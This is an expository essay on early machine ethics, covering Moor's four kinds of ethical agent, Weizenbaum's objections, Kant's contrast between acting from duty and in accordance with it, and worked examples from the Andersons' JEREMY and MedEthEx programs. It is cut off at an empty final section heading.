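# Moral computation and moral reasoning: what early machine ethics claimed for machines, and how the claim has fared

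## The question and the distinctions it depends on

In machine ethics, philosophers and computer scientists try to give machines ethical principles, or a procedure for finding them, so that the machines treat people acceptably when no one is controlling them. The older field of computer ethics deals with how people should use computers. Early writers on machine ethics claimed that a program could calculate the right act in a moral dilemma and cite a principle for it. Their critics mostly agreed that machines calculate, but denied that calculating is moral reasoning. The argument has continued on and off since the 1970s.

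A small case shows what the two sides disagree about. A robot caring for an elderly woman at home reminds her at nine in the morning to take her medicine. She knows what the medicine is for and refuses it. The robot can accept her refusal, in which case she may come to harm, or call her doctor, which bypasses a competent adult in a decision about her own body. Robots roughly like this already exist. In *Machine Ethics*, a 2011 essay collection, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson describe a demonstration video in which a reminder robot asks a woman to show it her empty pillbox and then lectures her on the importance of her medication, while a relative watches over the internet. They remark that the lecture shows little respect for her autonomy if she is a competent adult.

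Suppose that calling the doctor is right in this case, because the drug is for her heart and she has already missed three doses. Three robots all make the call. The first chooses between its two options at random. The second counts refusals and calls after the third, whatever the drug is. The third estimates the harm of another missed dose, checks how well she understands her situation, weighs the harm against her right to decide for herself, and calls because the harm has become serious. Nobody would say that the first robot reasoned morally, and few would say it of the second. People disagree about the third, even though they accept that it got the answer right. What would it have to do, beyond giving the right answer, to count as reasoning morally?

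### Four things that come apart

The debate often runs together a correct output, a justification for it, the reasoning that produced it, and responsibility for it.

A moral output is a verdict, recommendation or action that people can judge right or wrong, however it came about. The three robots all give the same moral output. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor distinguished two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it is just ending up with a course of action, while the broad sense also includes the investigating and comparing beforehand. Someone who picks a card for a magician decides only in the narrow sense, and so does the random robot. Moor thought computers could decide in the broad sense too. His example was A. L. Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it might reach,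 and improved its scoring by playing.

A justification can be good and have nothing to do with how the decision was made. The random robot could play a recording of sound reasons for calling a doctor every time it happened to call one. Moor pointed out that justification matters more for some decisions than for others. If a man regularly picks winning horses, it hardly matters that he cannot explain how. But there is no list of correct grades to check a professor's grades against, so anyone who wants to know whether she grades well has to look at her reasons. The case of the refused medicine is much more like grading than picking horses, which is why early machine ethics put so much weight on a machine's ability to give reasons for its decisions.

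Moor held that evidence about a computer's internal process is useful but in principle dispensable. People judge one another competent without looking inside anyone's head, and good enough performance would support the same inference about a machine, though he allowed that a program that performs well in general may contain hidden bugs. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) distinguish two senses of "reasoning". The demanding sense may require conscious thought or a grasp of why the matter is significant, while the weak sense covers any processing of information that yields a solution to a problem. Even in the weak sense, they do not count every problem-solving machine as a moral reasoner. For example, a machine might infer a patient's blood sugar from a camera image and offer insulin when the level reaches a set threshold. It solves a hard factual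 problem but only a trivial ethical one, because whoever wrote the rule has already settled the ethical question. A machine would have a real ethical problem to solve if it had to work out for itself when protecting a patient's health should outweigh her autonomy.

Responsibility is the easiest of the four to treat as a separate question, though it is not entirely separate. If the robot calls the doctor for no good reason and the woman suffers for it, somebody must answer for that. In 1979 Moor held that computers are causally responsible for their decisions but not legally or morally responsible, so human beings have a continuing duty to check them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes liability, which concerns who caused a harm and who must pay, from the capacity to understand what a norm requires, reason about it and control one's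 conduct accordingly. A manufacturer can be held liable without anyone examining how the robot works internally. But the capacity includes reasoning, so a critic who says that a machine cannot be responsible in that sense has also taken a position on whether it can reason.

### Kant's contrast and Moor's four kinds of agent

The idea that a right act can lack something morally important is much older than computers. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished acting in accordance with duty from acting from duty. In his example, a shopkeeper charges a child the same price as everyone else. If he does so because a reputation for cheating would ruin him, his conduct accords with duty but earns no moral credit. He acts from duty only if he charges the fair price because it is his duty. Present-day philosophers ask a related question when they ask whether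 someone acted for the right reasons, meaning the considerations that make the act right.

The robot with the counter acts in accordance with duty at most. Whether the robot that weighs harm against autonomy does more depends on what acting from a principle requires. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, borrowed the form of Kant's contrast and thought it a coherent possibility that robots would one day act from ethical principles and not merely according to them. But he meant less by "from" than Kant did. Kant required a motive, respect for the moral law, which only a being with motives can have. Moor seems to require only that the principles be in the machine and help determine what it does. Readers who take "from" in Kant's sense will therefore find Moor's claim absurd, though it may seem hard to deny in the sense he intended.

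Moor's four kinds of ethical agent clarify the weaker demand. An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designers have built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety or security. A cash machine checks the customer's balance, pays out the right sum and limits daily withdrawals, all without representing honesty. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and use it to work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor had no working example. He pointed to Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act, and imagined a robot that would distribute aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. A *full ethical agent*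 also makes ethical judgements, but has consciousness, free will and intentionality (having mental states that are about something, as a belief is about what is believed). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor argued that the field should aim to build explicit agents. He thought implicit agents were too modest a goal, but did not expect full agents to be achievable, at least for the time being.

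Moor conceded that the scheme's distinction between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree, and Anderson and Anderson report that some would put a machine that learned its ethics through a neural network in a grey area between the two. A deeper problem is that Moor summarises the explicit agent as one that will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, which are very different conditions. A machine that acts as if it had principles gives the right outputs, but whether it has them depends on how it produces those outputs, which is what the critics care about. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, rejects the scheme entirely and argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all.

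### Minds and programs

Part of the disagreement comes from functionalism, a general theory of mind which holds that a state counts as mental because of the part it plays, whatever it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state bodily damage typically causes and that in turn causes distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. A belief is whatever plays a belief's part in inference and action. If functionalism is correct, a computer could in principle have the same mental states as a brain, provided its internal states stood in the right relations to one another and to the world.

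Functionalism does not imply that any actual robot has such states. That depends on what goes on inside it, which differs greatly among three kinds of program. The oldest kind follows rules that people wrote. MYCIN, a medical program that Moor discussed in 1979, had over 200 rules, each pairing a set of conditions with a conclusion or an action, and it could explain to a physician how it had reached its advice about an infection. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. A neural network consists of simple, connected numerical units, and nobody writes its rules. It is given examples, commonly with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections in small steps until the outputs fit. It can then respond to new cases, but what it has learned is spread over many numbers, and no principle can be read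 from any one of them. A language model is a very large neural network that learns from enormous quantities of writing to predict the next fragment of a text, and it usually gets further training to make its answers useful. Asked about the refused medicine, it will produce a verdict and fluent reasons. Unlike MYCIN's explanations, which drew on the rules it had used to reach its conclusions, these reasons are more generated text and may or may not describe what led to the verdict.

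### How the debate began

Almost all the founding arguments are older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which argued that computers should never be given some tasks, including those of a judge or a psychiatrist. Moor (1979) quoted him and replied that how well computers can make decisions is an empirical question. Moor kept only one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) doubts that anyone could enforce this prohibition, because values are already intertwined with the way computers make decisions.

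The name of the field dates from 1987, when the science writer Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine*. His article, *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop 1987), began from Asimov's three laws, which he described as engineering safeguards. There was little organised work until 2005. That autumn AAAI, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held a symposium on machine ethics, chaired by the computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen. The nineteen papers listed in AAAI (2005) range from a project for a mobile robot based on utilitarianism to "A Critical View" of machine ethics, so sceptics were involved early on. One researcher whose paper the organisers had rejected complained, in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, that every paper on implementation used logic except Marcello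 Guarini's, which used a trained neural network. The complaint overlooks a paper on what statistics could do for ethics, but it fairly reflects how much the early debate focused on rules.

In the summer of 2006, the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on machine ethics. It included Moor's paper on the kinds of ethical agent and *Why Machine Ethics?* by Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006). The Andersons and Armen, meanwhile, had built a program that advised on what to do when patients refuse treatment. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* came out in 2009, and its publisher advertised it as the first book on the challenge of building artificial moral agents.

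### Two readings of the computational stance

In this report, the "computational stance" is the view that a machine can compute correct moral outputs without moral reasoning in the full human sense. The label is for convenience, and no school called itself that. People who accept the view can mean quite different things by it.

Some mean that machines can *only* compute. Weizenbaum, quoted in *Judging Computation*, wrote that "judgment" is the wrong word for what a computer does, because its decision would be "nothing more than a determined calculation". On this reading, the robot that weighs harm against autonomy still leaves something out, even when its phone call is correct.

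Others mean that computing is *enough*. Moor observed that a chess program plays chess without consciousness; what matters is that it receives the information it needs and processes it well. On this view, there is no reason ethics should be different. Susan Anderson requires slightly more. As Anderson and Anderson summarise her view, people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can state, in language they understand, an acceptable principle that it used to calculate its behaviour.

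The two readings are compatible, since someone could hold that machines only compute and that a care robot needs nothing more. Where the parties disagree depends on what computing is supposed to be enough for. One can make the modest claim that it is enough for treating patients decently without taking a position on minds. The claim that it is enough to make the robot a moral reasoner is much bolder, and would require functionalism or something close to it. The "only" in the other reading also implies that human beings do something besides computing when they judge, which a functionalist may well deny.

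The claims also differ in how easily they can be tested. If care robots regularly called the doctor when they should have accepted a refusal, and did so because they lacked feeling or understanding, that would count against the modest claim, and testing could in principle reveal it. The view that machines only compute is harder to test, because people who hold it already accept that the machine may get the answer right.

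## The case that computing the right act is enough

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, announced that machines could already think and learn, and would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded that further significant progress was extremely unlikely, because intelligent behaviour always draws on capacities that nobody can program. Moor thought in 1979 that both sides had gone beyond their evidence. He held that how well a computer can do a given intellectual task is an empirical question, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would ever do as well as people.

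Moor expected computers' competence to differ from one area to the next. The program DENDRAL, which works out a molecule's structure from mass spectrometer readings, was an expert by the best human standards on certain families of molecules, but a novice or worse over most of chemistry. Whether computers can do chemistry therefore has no single answer. Moor said much the same of ethics in 2007, when he wrote that a robot might decide well in some situations and badly in others.

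Weizenbaum objected that a computer is always an outsider to human affairs, and so must decide on bases that no human being should accept. Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer may be very good at treating bacterial infections though it never has one. The reply works if someone could supply the information the outsider lacks, but Weizenbaum presumably thought that some of what a judge knows cannot be supplied.

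Even if a computer can make a decision competently, we still have to decide whether to let it. Moor separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people could make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the authority. Moor then considered three plausible rules for withholding such authority from computers and found a counterexample to each.

- *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* It would be an absurd intrusion for a computer to decide which shoe someone puts on first. But if a program's diagnoses saved many more lives than doctors' diagnoses, the doctors' wish to decide would have to give way.
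- *Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently.* Some work is so dull or dangerous that it would be better to accept slightly worse decisions and spare people from doing it.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* Suppose that computer-driven cars greatly reduced deaths on the road, and that accidents soared whenever passengers took over. There would then be a strong moral case for not letting them take over.

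This leaves a case-by-case judgement about consequences, made in light of values that people have set. In a later, more everyday example from Moor, a robot may be competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she would still be justified in wanting to choose it herself.

The distinction is less clear for the care robot. The moral question it has to answer is whether to override the woman's refusal. Answering it well requires identifying which decisions are hers to make, so competence in cases like this includes recognizing when to leave a decision to someone else.

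### The chess comparison

By 2007 the main objection to ethical robots was that they would lack consciousness, free will, and feeling. Moor answered the first two points by comparing ethics to chess. A program with no consciousness, whose moves are causally determined, can still play chess at championship level, so ethics may not require consciousness or free will either.

The comparison makes clear that people doing something consciously does not show that it can only be done consciously. Even people do not always decide consciously. A driver in heavy traffic, as Moor pointed out in 1979, makes complex decisions while thinking about something else. A critic who thinks ethics requires consciousness therefore has to explain what consciousness contributes. Some critics do, and their arguments are discussed later.

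But chess differs from ethics because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In Moor's 1979 terms, board games have "clear standards", so a long enough record shows whether a player is any good. He accepted in 2007 that ethics has fuzzier standards, which leave room for disagreement. Nobody can therefore establish a robot's moral competence by counting its wins. Moor's medical example, MYCIN, is a better comparison, since even experts disagree about some of the therapies it recommended. It is also less impressive, because the most it could get was the experts' approval.

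The second difference concerns motive. A winning chess move wins no matter who plays it or why, even if the player found it by luck. If ethics is like that, a machine that reliably finds the right act is doing ethics. Kant's followers think ethics is not like that, because they assess the motive as well as the act. The chess comparison cannot show that they are wrong, because it assumes that motive does not matter. This problem does not affect the modest claim that computing is enough for treating patients decently, but it weakens any attempt to use chess to show that a machine can do everything a person does in judging morally.

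Moor also argued that robots may not need free will for the reason people often say we do, which is to overcome our weak or base natures. Nobody has to give a robot a base nature, and he asked why ethical robots couldn't be "more like angels than us." This addresses one reason for wanting free will but not another, the idea that only someone who could have done otherwise deserves praise or blame. Moor was content to give up praise and blame for explicit ethical agents and have us repair any that go wrong.

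He took the lack of empathy more seriously, since people learn much about one another's needs through their own feelings. He suggested giving the robot a theory of human needs, including the behavioural signs to watch for, so that it could infer people's needs without having feelings itself. This may well work for the signs its designers thought to include, but the robot could miss others.

The objection he thought "probably the most serious" was that computers lack common sense. Suppose the woman refuses her medicine because the tablets are a different colour from last week's. Most people would realise that the pharmacy may have made a mistake. A robot that takes in the number of refusals, the name of the drug and the expected harm would miss this and call the doctor to report the refusal. In 2009 Moor repeated that computers work best in well-defined domains. He replied that robots were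 improving (driverless cars had crossed open deserts) and that a robot without common sense might still do well enough in a limited set of situations, such as disaster relief.

The reply is reasonable as engineering, but when designers limit a domain, they decide in advance which facts can matter, and much of moral judgement is noticing which facts matter. The narrower the domain, the more of the ethics the designers have already done. The chess comparison obscures this because everything relevant to a chess move is on the board or in the record of the game. Better machines could still overcome this objection, but it is not obvious that they could overcome the objections about consciousness and free will.

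### Right acts without responsible agents

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson gave a more general answer to critics who list what machines lack. They distinguished doing the right act and justifying it by an acceptable principle from being morally responsible for the act. They accepted that responsibility requires intentionality and, in some sense, free will, and that it would be hard to show that a machine has either. But they held that a machine needs neither to do the right thing in a dilemma and cite the principle it is following.

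Susan Anderson's *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* (2005) illustrated the distinction with Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man". The later robots in the story are predictable and follow their ethical laws only because people programmed them to, so we would not hold them responsible for what they do. Andrew, the hero, keeps finding creative ways to follow the same laws. He chooses the death of his body over the death of his aspirations, and argues that this does not break the law requiring him to preserve himself. Readers come to believe that he means what he does and could have done otherwise, but both kinds of robot can do the right thing.

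Some writers have not kept these questions separate. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, reproduces a slide from an IBM presentation of 1979, the year of Moor's first paper on the subject. The slide says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. Moor accepted something close to the premise but rejected the conclusion, because the people who delegate a decision can answer for it. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, makes a subtler objection. It grants that computers may not make worse decisions, but argues that their decisions are different in kind, because only someone harmed by a moral agent can say that she has been *wronged*. Being unable to say this is a real loss to a patient whom a robot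 has treated badly, but it gives no reason to think that the robot will treat patients badly more often.

So an agent can act rightly without being responsible for the act. It is a separate question whether the Andersons draw the line in the right place, since they count justification among the things a machine can do without intentionality. To justify an act is to tell someone why it was right, and a critic may say that a machine can do this only if its words mean something to it. Justification would then require intentionality, as responsibility does. The Andersons can reply that the patient only needs a principle she can understand and check. But that is a less demanding sense of "justify" than the critic's, and they would need to show that it is enough for moral reasoning as well as for reassurance.

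The Andersons answered the objection about emotion in the same way. Humans need empathy to be sensitive to suffering, they argued, but it doesn't follow that a machine does, if its designers can train it to take suffering into account. They added that emotions also get in the way, because people become "carried away" and abandon their principles. The computer scientist Rosalind Picard objected, citing the neurologist Antonio Damasio's finding that people who lack emotion repeat the same bad decisions or fail to decide in time. The Andersons replied that evolution may have given humans a roundabout way of making good decisions, and that engineers can build systems that learn from their errors and decide within a time limit without emotion. This is a good answer if emotion contributes speed and information, but it doesn't address the view that a being without feelings cannot understand why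 suffering matters.

The Andersons dealt with virtue ethics more briefly. Virtue ethicists ask what sort of person one should be, and treat what to do as secondary. The Andersons thought character irrelevant for machines, since we care only about how machines act, and Anderson added that anyone who wants to make virtues precise must spell them out in terms of actions. Many virtue ethicists would deny that this is possible, because they think only a kind person can see what kindness requires in a new situation. If they are right, leaving out character affects how the machine acts, which is what the Andersons cared about.

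### Advisers first

Anderson wanted the field to begin with programs that advise people, and only later to build machines that act on ethical principles. She gave four practical reasons. An adviser can serve a small group of people in a limited range of circumstances, as MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for health workers, did. The public will accept an adviser more easily because people still make the decisions. Its users can supply the information it needs. And where experts in ethics disagree, it can leave the decision to its users, whereas a machine that acts on its own must either do nothing or choose arbitrarily.

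Her fifth reason, which she thought better than the others, was that building an adviser lets us put off deciding whether the machine itself has moral standing, that is, whether its own interests count. A robot that tries to produce the greatest total happiness must determine whether to include its own happiness before it can add anything up. The same question arises for any ethical theory on which the agent's interests matter along with other people's. A program that advises a nurse about a patient can leave itself out. Anderson did not expect the question to be easy. Philosophers have tied moral standing to the capacity to suffer, to self-consciousness and to the ability to want the thing one has a right to. Whatever a robot said about itself, sceptics could reply that someone had programmed it to say so.

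The proposal is sensible, but it does not settle the dispute about moral reasoning. A robot that calls the doctor and a program that tells a nurse to call the doctor might run the same calculation, and if the first does not reason morally, neither does the second. The safeguard also depends on the nurse's judgment. Moor had warned in 1979 against justifying decisions with "the computer says so". A company might announce that a computer had decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when the computer had only picked out the fifth with the least seniority. People who treat advice in that way have handed over the decision without admitting it.

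In *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), an interview with the Andersons by Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos, Susan Anderson gave a working answer to the question she had wanted to postpone. She said that until machines show the qualities of full ethical agents, we need not worry about respecting their autonomy and may design them to serve us.

### Citing a principle and being moved by it

Moor thought that explicit agents could act from ethics, and the Andersons wanted more from a machine than correct verdicts. Susan Anderson distinguished two kinds of machine. In the first, the designer follows ethical principles in limiting what the machine does. The second has the principles, or has learned them from examples, and uses them to guide its own conduct. She wrote that only in the second case is "the machine itself" reasoning on ethical matters, as shown by its ability to judge a dilemma nobody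 has presented to it before. The Andersons jointly required the machine to have a principle it could appeal to, and cited Kant in support.

Kant supports this case only in part. The Andersons explained acting from duty as *consciously* following a principle, but they also held that a machine needs no consciousness to do and justify the right act. They took the explicit principle from Kant, without the consciousness or the motive.

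The care robot that merely counts refusals could be given a second program, which searches a library of respectable principles for one that fits whatever the first program has done and reads it out. This robot would always have a principle to cite, but the principle would have no effect on what it did. The Andersons can exclude it because they require the machine to be *following* the principle it cites. In a program with written rules, an engineer can check this by changing the weight given to autonomy and seeing whether the robot makes fewer calls.

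Moor has more difficulty. He proposed to test a robot's competence by asking whether its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision makers. The two-program robot could pass that test as long as its decisions happened to be defensible. Moor could accept this, since he thought evidence about inner workings was in principle unnecessary. But then passing the test cannot show that a robot acts *from* its principles, which was the more ambitious half of his claim.

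He did offer another way to support it, suggesting that we take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance" toward robots. This means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. We could then say that a robot believes certain ethical principles, wants to do the right thing, and acts accordingly, much as a word processor corrects our spelling because it "believes" we should spell differently. But we could equally say that a cash machine wants to protect its customers' money, and Moor classed cash machines as merely implicit agents. The intentional stance may be a good way to predict what robots will do, but it cannot distinguish between robots that act from ethics and robots that only act according to it.

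Even a robot that passes the engineer's check might be missing something, because it is possible to follow a rule without caring about its purpose. A clerk who thinks a benefits rule is pointless is still following it if her decisions change whenever the rule does. We care about people's motives partly for a practical reason. Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest for the sake of his reputation, will cheat once he is sure that nobody will find out. This reason largely doesn't apply to a machine with no interests of its own, because it has nothing to gain by cheating. Kant's view that the act has no moral worth still applies, but Moor and the Andersons could accept that. Their harder problem is that someone who cares about a rule's purpose can also tell when following the rule would defeat that purpose. A machine that cannot do this will sooner or later get a case wrong.

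All this assumes that someone can find out which considerations produced the verdict. *What machines shouldn't do* uses a standard close to Moor's but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that we judge evaluations by the considerations behind them, and that we cannot assess the evaluations of present-day AI because it cannot supply those considerations. The founders are not far from their critics on this point, and the Andersons' argument did not defend every machine that gives good answers. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson doubted that anyone could ever guarantee ethical behaviour from deep-learning systems (large neural networks trained on data), because they arise "in a black-box fashion" from data that nobody has vetted.

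### Are explicit agents agents at all?

In his 2006 paper on machine ethics, Moor anticipated two arguments for drawing a bright line between human beings and machines. The first is that only full ethical agents are ethical agents at all. The second is that no machine can become a full ethical agent, because no machine can have consciousness, intentionality and free will. He thought machine ethics remained possible whichever argument one accepted.

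Wandmacher defends the first argument and does not dispute Moor's rejection of the second. On this view, moral machines are possible, but they would have to be full moral agents. Something that only models moral behaviour, or that people can use in morally charged situations, is not a lesser kind of agent, just as a flight simulator is not a lesser kind of aircraft.

One reply is that agency can be partial. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn holds that at least some artificial systems can be moral agents in a basic sense, though she agrees with Moor that they fall short of full ethical agency. Another reply is to stop calling the machines agents. Even if Wandmacher is right that the care robot is not an agent, it can still call the doctor when it ought to, and a program can still work out from a stated principle that calling is right. The objection also doesn't apply to the Andersons' advisers,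 because people can take a program's advice without thinking it is an agent.

If explicit ethical agents are not agents, however, Moor has to withdraw the claim that they would act *from* ethics, because only an agent can act from anything. Susan Anderson's claim that the machine itself is reasoning also becomes harder to defend.

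## What the first moral programs calculated

The first moral programs were much simpler than the imaginary care robot of the earlier sections, and anyone can check most of their calculations by hand. They are good evidence about the computational stance because one can see exactly what the machine did and what people had to do before it could run.

### Utilitarian arithmetic

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen began with the moral theory that looks easiest to program. Hedonistic act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Jeremy Bentham, one of its founders, described applying it as a kind of arithmetic. In full, the calculation multiplies three estimates for each person and adds up the results:

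total net pleasure = sum over persons of (intensity × duration × probability)

Intensity runs from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and duration can be in days.

Suppose a woman wants to cheer up her elderly mother. She could take her on a trip, which her mother would greatly enjoy for three days if her health holds (a probability of 0.5). The woman's brother would have to look after the children for two days and would very probably (0.9) be mildly annoyed. Multiplying intensity, days and probability gives 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 for the mother and −1 × 2 × 0.9 = −1.8 for the brother, a total of 1.2. Or she could spend the weekend at her mother's house, which would probably (0.8) give her mother mild pleasure for two days. That scores 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so she should visit. But if the chance of good health were 0.6, the trip would score 3.6 − 1.8 = 1.8, and she should take the trip.

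The arithmetic is trivial, and it doesn't help with choosing between 0.5 and 0.6. That choice is at least a factual question, which a doctor might help with. It is less clear what kind of question someone answers by deciding that great enjoyment is worth exactly twice as much as mild enjoyment, or that the brother's annoyance belongs on the same scale as the mother's pleasure. The woman made all the estimates, which required most of the moral judgment in the example.

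*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called JEREMY that carried out a simplified version. The user typed in each possible action and the name of each person affected, then chose one of five levels of pleasure and one of three levels of likelihood, which the program counted as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The user could not enter duration. In JEREMY's terms, the trip scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 and the visit scores 0.8. If the woman raises the likelihood that her mother will enjoy the trip by one step, to "very likely", the trip also scores 0.8, and JEREMY presents both acts as equally correct. So the advice also depends on how finely the program lets its user describe the situation.

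Anderson and colleagues concluded that, given the same data, machines can follow this theory at least as well as people, and perhaps better. An ideal program would calculate strictly where people guess, would favour nobody, and would consider every possible action. JEREMY did calculate strictly, but its impartiality and its range of actions depended on the user, because it counted only the people the user named and compared only the actions the user thought of. If the woman forgets her brother, the total treats everyone on her list impartially but leaves him out.

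The team gave up utilitarianism for a different reason. They wanted verdicts that matched expert ethicists' intuitions, and most ethicists think the theory can permit violating individual rights, such as by killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. The program was already applying the theory correctly, so better arithmetic would not have answered this objection.

### Learning a rule from refused treatment

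Their next program used the ideas of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that morality consists of several duties and not one supreme principle. Ross called them prima facie duties, obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. He listed seven, including keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, doing good and not doing harm. He offered only intuition for deciding between duties that conflict. Anderson and colleagues objected that this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, and set out to find a decision procedure.

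They took their method from John Rawls, who proposed that we go back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit, a result he called reflective equilibrium. In the team's version, ethicists give verdicts on cases they agree about, a learning program searches for a principle that fits those verdicts, and the team tests the principle on further cases.

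The program, MedEthEx, advised on a single kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The team scored both acts on three duties familiar from medical ethics: avoiding harm (nonmaleficence), doing good (beneficence) and respecting the patient's autonomy.

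| Score | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | The act will likely prevent severe harm | The act will likely improve quality of life significantly | The worker accepts a fully autonomous refusal |
| +1 | The act will likely prevent some harm | The act will likely improve it somewhat | The worker accepts a refusal that is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | No harm is at stake | No benefit is at stake | – |
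| −1 | The act will likely lead to some preventable harm | The other act would likely have improved it somewhat | The worker tries again |
| −2 | The act will likely lead to severe preventable harm | The other act would likely have improved it significantly | – |

A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands her situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain, the effects of medication and irrational fears. The harm at stake may be absent, moderate or severe, the benefit may be absent, moderate or large, and the refusal may or may not be fully autonomous, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

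The team gave MedEthEx verdicts on four of them:

- A patient with a dangerous infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He will probably die without it. *Accept.*
- A patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumours about its safety. *Accept.*
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. He has convinced himself that he has no cancer. *Try again.*
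- A patient refuses simple, safe surgery on a large facial growth that has damaged his career and social life. His doctor thinks that depression explains the refusal. *Try again.*

Swapping the two acts in each case gave four examples of a wrong preference. The program then took the differences between the two acts' scores and used inductive logic programming to search for logical conditions on them that held for all the right examples and none of the wrong ones. For the religious patient, accepting scores 4 points worse than trying again on harm, 4 points worse on benefit and 3 points better on autonomy.

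MedEthEx learned four clauses. Each clause sets a minimum for each of the three differences, and one act is preferable to the other if its differences meet every minimum in at least one clause.

| Clause | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | any | −2 |
| 4 | any | 3 | −2 |

For these eighteen cases, the clauses amount to the rule that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm, even slightly, or severely violate the duty to do good.

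A woman might refuse a blood-pressure tablet because a neighbour has told her, wrongly, that it causes blindness. She will probably come to some harm without it, though taking it would not improve her daily life. Trying again to persuade her scores +1 on harm, 0 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, and accepting her refusal scores −1, 0 and +1. The differences in favour of trying again are 2, 0 and −2. These meet clause 3, which requires at least 1 on harm and allows as low as −2 on autonomy. The differences in favour of accepting are −2, 0 and 2, which meet none of the clauses, so MedEthEx recommends that the health worker try again.

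Suppose someone corrects the neighbour's story and the patient still refuses, because she has thought about it and does not want to spend her old age taking tablets. Accepting her refusal then scores +2 on autonomy. The difference rises to 3, which meets clause 1, so the advice changes to accepting her refusal. The advice would be the same even if the tablets were keeping her alive. The verdict has been reversed by one point, which depends on somebody's judgement about whether her reasons are really her own. MedEthEx led users to the scores through a series of questions, using knowledge that ethicists had supplied, but the health worker still had to answer the questions.

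This method does more than add up duties the way Bentham added up pleasures. If each point of harm had a fixed weight *h* and each point of autonomy a fixed weight *a*, accepting a fully autonomous refusal that will lead to severe harm, with no benefit at stake, would require 3*a* to be greater than 4*h*. Challenging the woman who believed her neighbour would require 2*h* to be greater than 2*a*, so a point of harm would have to weigh more than a point of autonomy. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, and a fully autonomous refusal works as a veto instead. For these scores, Anderson and colleagues were right to say that simple weights could not express how the duties are related.

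MedEthEx gave the correct answer in all fourteen cases that it had not seen, but twelve of those answers followed from the training cases by an inference the team regarded as common sense: if an act is preferable in one case, it is also preferable in any case where each duty favours it at least as strongly. The religious patient's refusal should stand even though he will probably die, so every other fully autonomous refusal should stand too, which answers eight of the fourteen. The same inference from the other training cases answers four more. In the remaining two cases, one of which is that of the woman who believed her neighbour, a refusal that is not fully autonomous risks moderate or severe harm but would not reduce the patient's quality of life. The ethicists agreed with MedEthEx's answers here, but it reached them because its learning method gave priority to simple clauses, those that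 restricted as few duties as possible, and so left benefit out of clause 3.

The team took the verdicts they counted as correct from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's discussion of similar cases in a 1989 book on making decisions for patients, and from the project's own ethicist. They assumed that these views reflected a consensus among bioethicists. They may have been right, but the test measured agreement with a very small number of people.

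Still, the program found a principle that the Andersons believed nobody had stated explicitly before, although it was implicit in what ethicists said about cases. A health worker can read it, apply it and disagree with it. The Andersons also thought it supported Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help. That seems too strong, since any priority the rule gives to avoiding harm over providing benefit came from the verdicts, and the people who gave them may well have already accepted Ross's view.

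### From adviser to robot

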